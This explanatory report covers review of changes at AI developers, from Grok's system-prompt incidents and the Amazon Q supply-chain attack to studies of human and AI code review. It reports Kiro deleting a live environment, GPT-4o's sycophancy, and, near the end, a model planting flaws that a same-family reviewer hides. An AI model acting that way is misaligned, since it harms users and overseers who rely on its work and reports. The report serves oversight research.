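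xAI's systems let one person's edit reach the public, and it is unclear whether xAI had a rule that required the employee to ask first. Babuschkin wished the employee had asked, and blamed the change on a recent arrival from OpenAI who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. VentureBeat reported that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, responded by asking whether people could really change the prompt without review.

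For a short time, a line in Grok's system prompt made it ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said that Musk had not been involved, which nobody outside the company has confirmed. He also said that "the system is working as it should" because users could read the prompt. That openness did expose the change, but only after it had affected answers, and a less blatant instruction might have lasted much longer.

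The next unapproved change came less than three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone edited the prompt of the Grok account on X to make it give a particular response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary or a streaming service's new name. This time xAI said that it had a review process, which "was circumvented", as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported.

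xAI explained itself late the following day and promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not say who had made the change, or what happened to the staff responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. It also did not explain how they had got past the review. An administrator who switches off a review rule and an engineer who edits the live prompt directly need different fixes, so outsiders could not judge whether the promised checks would work.

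At about 11 p.m. on 7 July 2025, xAI updated a program that feeds into the Grok account on X, which restored a set of outdated instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI apologised, deleted the old code and said it had restructured the whole system. The failure resembles Knight Capital's, in which an update activated old code that nobody meant to run.

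xAI found the lines responsible through ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and a reviewer might well have questioned it. The other two seem harmless. They told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, the three lines led Grok to echo extremist views already present in a conversation. A reviewer who read only the text could easily have approved the last two, but trying the assembled prompt on a few hostile conversations before release would probably have revealed the problem.

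xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed or tested the update. Its explanation also leaves out an earlier change. Over the 4 July weekend, the company had edited Grok's published instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025) pointed out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* The offensive posts followed within days. Ablation is better evidence of a cause than timing, but xAI released only its conclusions, and both changes may have contributed.

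### Did xAI keep its promises?

xAI kept its promise to publish the prompts only in part. It did create a public collection of them, and it used that collection in mid-July, after users found that its new model, Grok 4, often searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), nothing in the official prompt told the model to do this. xAI added a line requiring independent analysis, and Willison, a programmer who follows these prompts closely, linked to the published edit.

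In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison observed that the line about political correctness, which xAI had blamed for the July posts, never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. Readers had therefore been checking a different text from the one Grok was using. Willison attributed the mismatch to xAI updating the published prompts by hand, and suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. xAI could also have its servers refuse any prompt whose hash does not match a published version.

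xAI's collection of system prompts was still on its GitHub page in October 2025, and a third-party listing, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, still included it in May 2026. But in April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. He may have thought xAI's collection too incomplete to count, or may not have had xAI in mind, so his remark is weak evidence that xAI had stopped publishing its prompts.

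xAI does not appear to have published anything that shows whether it now enforces review. The July timeline gives some indication of how well it was monitoring Grok. xAI says it noticed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July, but 16 hours from the time of the update runs to about 3 p.m., so Grok kept replying for at least three hours after xAI knew. If the promised team existed by then, it either lacked the authority to switch Grok off or was slow to use it.

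### An outsider's instructions in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that programmers can add to the code editor Visual Studio Code as an extension. In July 2025, AWS released a version of the extension that contained an outsider's instructions for an AI agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources.

AWS kept the extension's code in a public repository, where anyone could propose a change but outsiders should not have been able to merge one. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an access token in the settings of its build service that had more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to commit code directly to the repository, and the release process automatically included that code. Red Hot Cyber, drawing on the original report by the news site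 404 Media, dates the commit to 13 July and the release to 17 July, which left four days for a second person to compare the new version with the approved changes.

Other accounts put more blame on a reviewer. Advisor Perspectives' *Amazon’s AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025) says the hacker submitted a pull request in late June and Amazon approved it without spotting the malicious commands. AWS's version seems more likely. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* also mentions a pull request, but says the hacker planted the commands afterwards, which suggests the request was a way to gain access. Nobody outside Amazon can confirm this, and the hacker is not a reliable witness.

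The instructions never ran, because the code contained a syntax error. AWS therefore concluded that the attack had not changed any customer's systems. On the day the story broke, Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud, objected that the company could not know what had happened on its customers' computers. The syntax error answers that objection well, because AWS can demonstrate it from the code itself. But customers were protected by luck, and the extension had more than 950,000 installs across all versions.

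AWS revoked the token, removed the code, withdrew the release and published a clean version. It also gave the hash of the bad release so customers could check whether they had it. As in the Ultralytics attack, accurate provenance would have traced the release to the genuine repository and build service. A release step that rejected any commit without a second person's approval would have stopped the bad release, provided the token could not change that rule.

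### Kiro and the December 2025 outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a live system, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times. The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours, according to their account as relayed in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who operated them. The change did not need a second person's approval, as it normally would have.

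Amazon disputed the story in February 2026. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. The Stack quoted AWS as saying the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". AWS also said Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user configures it otherwise.

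TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Employees also described a second outage, involving Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident happened in an internal system, but Amazon has not said so.

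Whether the AI or the engineer was to blame matters less for the design of controls than it seems. In both accounts, one person could make a drastic change to a live service because the permissions were too broad. Amazon's point that a human could have made the same mistake is a good reason to require a second person's approval for everyone. The agent may still have increased the risk, because an engineer who has to type the command to delete a live system has a moment to reconsider, while one who has told an agent to fix a problem may not know that the agent could delete the system.

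Afterwards, AWS introduced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack pointed out that AWS did not define a "peer" or say whether the rule covers access by agents. The wording suggests that a colleague must approve an engineer's access. If the engineer then hands that access to an agent, the colleague has approved actions that neither of them can fully predict. Requiring separate approval for destructive commands, such as deleting a live environment, would address this case more directly.

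### Senior approval at Amazon's online shop

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early 2026, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) recounts what the press learned from internal documents. A draft for a meeting about the outages named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

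The Financial Times reported that Amazon would require more senior engineers to approve any AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer. Amazon told Rogelberg for *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026) that it had no such requirement. In its second public rebuttal of the newspaper in three weeks, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the error spread further than they should have.

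The two sides may be describing different stages of the same plan, since managers sometimes propose a rule and then drop it, but no public document resolves the disagreement. It would be wrong to cite Amazon as a company known to require senior approval for AI-assisted work.

Senior approval might not have prevented the wiki incident. A senior engineer would have caught the mistake if they knew the page was out of date, but one who relied on the same page would have agreed with it. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance. Limiting how far an error can spread would help regardless of who makes it.

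### GPT-4o passes its checks

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they expressed anger or proposed something rash. Platformer described the update as silent because users had no warning that the model would change, but the update had gone through OpenAI's normal approval process.

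OpenAI said in early May that its pre-release review included automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts and a trial with a small share of users. The evaluations looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy. It gave more weight to the favourable evaluation and trial results and launched the model.

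Users objected, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the measurements look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. The company did not publish the test results, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly the experts had objected or how much harm the model did in those three days.

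The trial was particularly likely to miss this fault because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged it partly by whether users liked it. People tend to enjoy agreement and praise, so the same bias could affect both the training and the test. More approvers would have helped little if they had all looked at the same results. OpenAI needed a measurement that did not depend on pleasing the user, or a rule that let the experts' doubts delay the release.

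### Four kinds of failure

Sorting the cases by what went wrong is more useful for choosing a remedy than sorting them by whether an AI system was involved. Some entries in the table are provisional because the companies left out important details.

| Case | What failed | What would probably have stopped the change |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Approval was not technically enforced, if xAI required it at all | A system that rejects prompt edits without a second approval |
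| Grok, May 2025 | Approval was not technically enforced | The same system, with no way for one employee to bypass it |
| Grok, July 2025 | Weak release process | Testing the complete prompt, including text that other programs add |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Excessive permissions, then a weak release process | A narrower token, or a release step that rejects unapproved commits |
| AWS outage, December 2025 | Excessive permissions | A narrower role, or a second approval for destructive commands |
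| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Approval on the wrong evidence | An evaluation of sycophancy, or more weight for the testers' doubts |

Technical enforcement would have addressed most of these failures, and it is cheap compared with training a model. Its main drawback is that it slows the response when something goes wrong. In July, for instance, xAI needed to be able to change or disable Grok quickly. An emergency override like Google's would avoid most of the delay, but someone could misuse it to make a change like the one in May.

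Enforcing review requirements would not have helped with GPT-4o, because OpenAI had followed its own process. It might not have stopped the July update to Grok either, because a colleague could have approved the code without seeing which instructions it would revive. Someone has to decide in advance what evidence an approver needs, which is harder than requiring an approval.

### The changes nobody hears about

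These cases show that each kind of failure happens, but not how often. Companies rarely announce that a reviewer stopped a bad change. Suppose reviewers at one company stop 95 of 100 harmful changes, and the press reports two of the five that get through. A second company has no review and makes only two harmful changes, both of which the press reports. The two companies would look the same to the public, even though the first depends heavily on review.

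Publicly known cases also tend to be changes with obvious effects. Anyone could see that Grok was discussing South Africa in reply to a question about baseball, or that Amazon's customers could not check out. An edit that made a chatbot slightly more favourable to one company's products might never be discovered. Platformer expected later attempts to influence chatbots to be subtler than the one in May. If that is right, more of them will go unreported.

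The GPT-4o change is the only one of the six in the table known to have gone through its full approval process. Most of the others seem either to have required no review or to have bypassed it. The cases are therefore much better evidence about gaps in the rules than about how carefully reviewers read what they approve. Developers could reduce this bias in the evidence by publishing how many changes their reviewers reject and why, but a low number would not necessarily mean lax review, because careful authors give reviewers less to reject.

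## Reviewing code that AI systems write, 2025–2026

Even where every change must be reviewed, reviewers now have far more to read because AI systems write most of the code at several developers. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, according to a press report that Zhong and colleagues cite.

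Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company suspected that even this was too high. The 80% is also approximate, because Anthropic's system for attributing code misses some of what Claude writes, and the remaining lines include files that other programs generated. For review, the raw line count is still more useful, because reviewers have to read padded code as well as useful code.

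Suppose ten engineers each merge 200 lines a day, and their colleagues read 300 lines an hour, about the fastest rate that programmers' rules of thumb allow. Reviewing all the code once takes about 7 hours a day in total, or 40 minutes per engineer. At eight times the volume, it takes about 53 hours, or more than five hours per engineer. Few people can read code carefully for that long each day, even if they have more time for it because they no longer type much code. If the team kept spending 7 hours a day on review, it would have to read 2,400 lines an hour or leave seven eighths of the code unread.

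### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

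The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025. He and colleagues credit AI use with a gain of about 1.5 times. They are more confident that there was a gain than they are of its size, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

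| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total volume of pull requests had tripled, so the number that received a human comment rose by roughly two thirds, even though these shares make it look as though people were reviewing less. The number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention, and the company handled the rest through quick approvals or automation. Late in the study, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically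 after an AI review.

Careful review also became slower. Among merged changes that received a human comment, the slowest tenth once took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring for ordinary software, but both measures depend on somebody noticing a fault within days or weeks, so neither would detect a subtle security flaw or a small error in how a program scores a model's answers. The company also had many new code repositories and no limit on AI spending, so the researchers regard its output gains as an upper bound for other companies.

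### What happened in open-source projects

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests that AI agents had written received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to 14%, the usual rate for human-written ones. Open-source maintainers may have become warier as strangers sent them more AI-written code, whereas a company can decide to trust its own engineers' tools. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim to know the reason, and some of their trends reversed when they made different but equally defensible choices in the analysis.

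One study examined how practitioners explain what is happening to code review as AI systems write more code. The researchers collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the arguments in a random sample of 3,100, and worked out by hand how the arguments fit together. The result is a diagram of 26 factors and 67 links between them. In one chain, a larger volume of code leads people to read less deeply, so they miss more and learn less about the codebase, which makes their next review harder. Practitioners also complained that AI-written code looks polished, which makes reviewers less careful, and that there is often nobody to ask why the code works the way it does. They disagreed about whether automated review makes software better or worse.

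These claims are all plausible, but none is a measurement. The sample over-represents enthusiasts and companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of it. Agarwal and colleagues present the diagram as a set of hypotheses for others to test.

Zhong and colleagues studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects. They divided each project's history into a period before AI reviewers, a period with language models that comment on a change, and a period with agents that can also search the project and run tools. In the last period, projects that had adopted AI reviewers gradually reached decisions 2.5 days sooner per thousand lines, and projects that had moved quickly to agents reached them 4.5 days sooner. Projects that had relied heavily on the earlier language models did not speed up.

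The study found no matching improvement in quality, but it measured quality by the absence of warning signs in the process, such as very large changes, and did not count missed bugs. The increase in warning signs came mainly from the rule against one reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes, which flagged 16% of pull requests with only human reviewers and 53% of those involving agents. A project that has one AI tool review everything will break this rule automatically, so the higher figure is weak evidence that review got worse.

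More worryingly, in most reviews that agents started or that several agents took part in, the agents inspected the code and posted a summary, and a person answered with one short comment. One person wrote "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. Such reviews would still be recorded as human reviews, though they resemble the primed checks in the hospital studies, where the second nurse already knew what the first expected to find.

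### How much AI reviewers catch

Anthropic runs an AI reviewer on nearly all of its own pull requests and began selling it in March 2026. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check the findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the tool. In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have stopped a service from authenticating users, and the engineer said they would not have noticed the problem.

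Anthropic later found in a retrospective test that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. That would be a valuable improvement, because those bugs had passed every check the company used at the time. Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the test produced.

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tool. The rise to 54% counts comments, which may not have identified real bugs. Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, but busy engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. Developers outside the company have been less receptive to AI reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an earlier paper by the team that studied the 207 projects, reports that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions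 from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been correct but trivial.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, because they started with bugs that people had already confirmed. They found 500 bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and another 500 that people discovered only afterwards, and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. They then gave AI agents a copy of the project as it was at the time and asked for a review, without telling them there was a bug. An agent succeeded if one of its five most serious findings matched the known bug. Three other AI models judged the matches and agreed closely with the researchers on a sample of 40.

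The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. The agent with Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those found only after merging. The test cannot show whether people or AI systems are better reviewers overall, because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and bugs they had missed.

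Several of the details matter for AI developers:

- On 800 further tasks from a large company's private code, the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%. More of these bugs required knowledge of the wider project. An AI developer's training code is probably closer to this than to a popular public project.
- Agents did worse on large changes, and on bugs that they could not find by reasoning about a small area of code.
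- Some agents believed misleading descriptions or comments in the code. A malicious author can write those to suit the attack.
- Even the best model ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps, so it relied mostly on reading, as people do.

The benchmark includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed. The headline score does not penalise false alarms, and models may have seen some of the public projects in training. Most of its authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. All the bugs were apparently accidental, so the results give little idea of how well agents would detect a concealed attack.

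A person and an AI reviewer working together may miss problems that one of them would have caught alone. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems than developers without them, but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to the places it had flagged. An organisation could avoid this by having the person read the change before seeing the AI's findings, although that would take longer.

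### Changes that no person approves

When Anthropic released its reviewer in March 2026, it stressed that the tool would not approve pull requests because approval was "still a human call". OpenAI lets some changes to at least one product through without human approval. Its agents write the code, request reviews from other agents, and revise the code until all the agent reviewers approve it. "Humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to", according to OpenAI's *harness engineering*.

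This does not show that OpenAI treats its training code or safeguards the same way. Its 2025 safety framework calls for several people to review changes to critical infrastructure, and a company can reasonably have looser rules for a product whose bugs cannot make it dangerous. OpenAI has not published which rule applies to each repository.

Anthropic may be moving in the same direction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Boris Cherny's scale of AI adoption. Cherny, who created Claude Code, put Anthropic at step 3 and "pushing toward 4". The paper describes step 3 as automated development in which people step in only for exceptions. But Anthropic was still calling human code review a bottleneck in mid-2026, which implies that people were still reviewing code.

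The safety case in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on people reviewing code before it entered the shared codebases. If people approve fewer of those changes, the safety case will depend more on other Claude models that monitor the work and on the company's belief that its models have no dangerous goals.

### Who is the second person?

A two-person rule is straightforward when one engineer writes a change and another reviews it, but less so when an agent writes the code. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to halve a penalty in the scoring program, looks over the result and approves it. The change passes if the agent counts as the author and the engineer as the reviewer. But she could also count as the author, because the change was her idea and the agent was her tool, in which case someone else still needs to review it.

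Agarwal and colleagues found that, for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agent-written changes receive more or less independent review than human-written ones therefore depends on whether that developer counts as independent.

The rules for SLSA's highest source level predate most of this work, but they are fairly clear that two people must be involved in every change. Only humans count as trusted people, so a change by the engineer needs review by one colleague, while a change by the agent needs two human reviewers. The engineer can presumably be one of those two, but her approval alone is not enough. An AI reviewer does not count toward the requirement, however good it is at finding bugs.

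The two ways of counting differ in what the engineer has to do. If she counts as the author of a change that an agent wrote, she doesn't have to review it and may never have read it, so her colleague could be the only person who has. Treating the agent as the author is safer because the engineer then counts as a reviewer, who is supposed to examine the change. It also works for changes that an agent starts without instructions from anyone. Enforcing this requires the agent to have its own account. If it commits code under the engineer's name, the repository won't show which of them wrote it, and a change that no person has read will look like her own work.

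### Three views of what people should approve

Requiring two people to read every change brings back the workload problem, and there are three serious proposals for dealing with it.

Some people want a person to approve every change to critical systems such as training code, safeguards or access rules, even if the change looks routine. The best argument is that people cannot remain in charge of a system they no longer understand. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. If an organisation stops reading its code for a few years, it may have no staff left who are able to read it.

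Bodkin and colleagues consider approval meaningless when the approvers don't understand the work, so they would add a test in which an independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as a change to a training method, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. As a group, they would need to thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but they would not have to explain why the resulting model acts as it does. If they failed, development of that work would stop until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release anything.

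Others would have people review only high-risk changes, even within critical systems, and leave the rest to automated checks. They argue that reviewers' attention is scarce and that compulsory approval wastes it. The figures from He and colleagues support this argument, since most of the extra human reviewing at that company consisted of approvals without comment. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that developers put more human and automated effort into reviewing complex changes.

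*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI review and testing should replace most human approval. An agent can read the whole project and its history, run the tests, write a fix and check that it works, at any hour and without getting tired. Monperrus argues that a person looking at hundreds of lines of AI-written code will usually approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. He thinks such approval slows everything down and provides only the appearance of safety. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code.

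His exceptions bring him close to the second group, though he expects the vast majority of changes to need only an agent's approval. He offers no new data, and some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. Much of it concerns how well AI systems write and repair code, not how well they review it. He also says human review takes 10–15% of working hours, but the median in the Google study he cites, by Sadowski and colleagues, was only about 6.5% of a 40-hour week. He describes agents' reviews as instantaneous and deterministic, but reviews by Anthropic's agents take 20 minutes, and a model can answer the same question differently each time.

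### Accountability

Naming an approver gives investigators someone to question and may also make the approver more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. The effect presumably weakens if an engineer has to approve 40 changes a day and everyone knows she cannot read them.

The proposed audits could restore some of that pressure without anyone reading every line. If the people responsible failed to understand 30% of a team's work, auditing ten randomly chosen pieces would reveal at least one failure about 97% of the time. If they failed to understand only 5%, the figure would be about 40%. Audits would therefore be good at detecting widespread failures of understanding but poor at finding a single neglected change. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for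 frontier AI that makes this kind of understanding a condition for continuing.

Monperrus suggests giving each reviewing agent a signed identity, so the record shows which agent approved a change. That would help investigators trace a mistake, but nobody can discipline or prosecute an agent. A company could make one manager responsible for the whole system of automated review, including its failures. The manager would have a reason to measure how well the system works, but could not vouch for any particular change.

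### Errors that models share

If the same model family writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may overlook the kind of mistake that the author tends to make. Monperrus concedes this and, to address missed defects, proposes requiring several independent agents, potentially based on different models, to agree.

How much a second AI reviewer helps depends on how often it misses the same bugs as the first. If each misses 28% of bugs, as the best one did on the public projects, both would overlook about 8% if their misses were independent and about 18% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. Yang and colleagues found that using multiple agents improved detection by only 4.7% and cost more than five times as much. Telling an agent to explore the project more thoroughly improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost a tenth more. The agents may have divided the work between them, so this isn't a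 clean test of whether their misses are correlated, but it suggests that extra agents add much less than independent reviewers would.

Deliberate sabotage would be worse. If a model had learned to plant flaws, a reviewer built on the same model might recognise them and not report them, and adding more copies of that reviewer would not help. A person would not have that fault, and hopefully neither would a model that another company trained. This is the best reason to have people review changes to training code and monitoring, even if AI reviewers become better at finding ordinary bugs.

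If people review only high-risk changes, somebody also has to decide which changes are risky. If an AI system from the same family as the one that wrote the code makes that decision, the same error can introduce a flaw and keep it from human reviewers. The length of a change is a poor guide to its risk, as the one-line authentication fault at Anthropic shows. Fixed rules are safer. For example, a company could require human approval for any change to certain files, and require two people to approve any change to the list of those files.

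### Speed

Automated review is by far the fastest option, but the other two may be more practical than the figure of 53 hours suggests. If a third of the ten engineers' code belonged to critical systems, a single review of all that code would take the team about 18 hours a day, or less than two hours per engineer. If only a tenth of the code were high-risk, reading it would take about 5 hours, which is less than the team spent on review before AI increased its output. Reading a random 5% of the remaining code would take another two and a half hours, and would show whether the automated checks were missing anything and whether the risk rules were leaving changes to those checks that a person should have read.

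A second human reviewer would double these figures. A company that counts the engineer who instructed the agent as one of the two reviewers should therefore give her time to read the code too.

### Measured detection

An AI reviewer that finds nearly two thirds of the bugs discovered only after merging is clearly worth running on every change. In experiments by Braz and colleagues, people who were not told to look for security problems missed most of the flaws. That result is not directly comparable with the AI figures, because the experiments used different flaws and different code.

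Monperrus has a reasonable case for removing people from the review of routine changes outside critical systems, since the realistic alternative is often a silent approval. The case for removing them from the review of critical changes is much weaker. The best agent missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, and agents did worse on private code. Few tests include deliberate attacks, and the one in Anthropic's risk report used simulated attacks by an older Claude model.

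These results will date quickly. If AI reviewers keep improving as fast as they did between February and July 2026, they could soon catch nearly all the bugs in the public benchmark, though progress may slow as the remaining bugs get harder. Yang and colleagues advise companies to build a similar benchmark from their own code history, by tracing past bugs to the changes that introduced them and checking whether an AI reviewer notices the bugs. An AI developer could do this separately for its product code, training code and safeguards, and repeat it with each new model. It would then know how well its AI reviewer handles each kind of change before deciding which ones people could stop reading.
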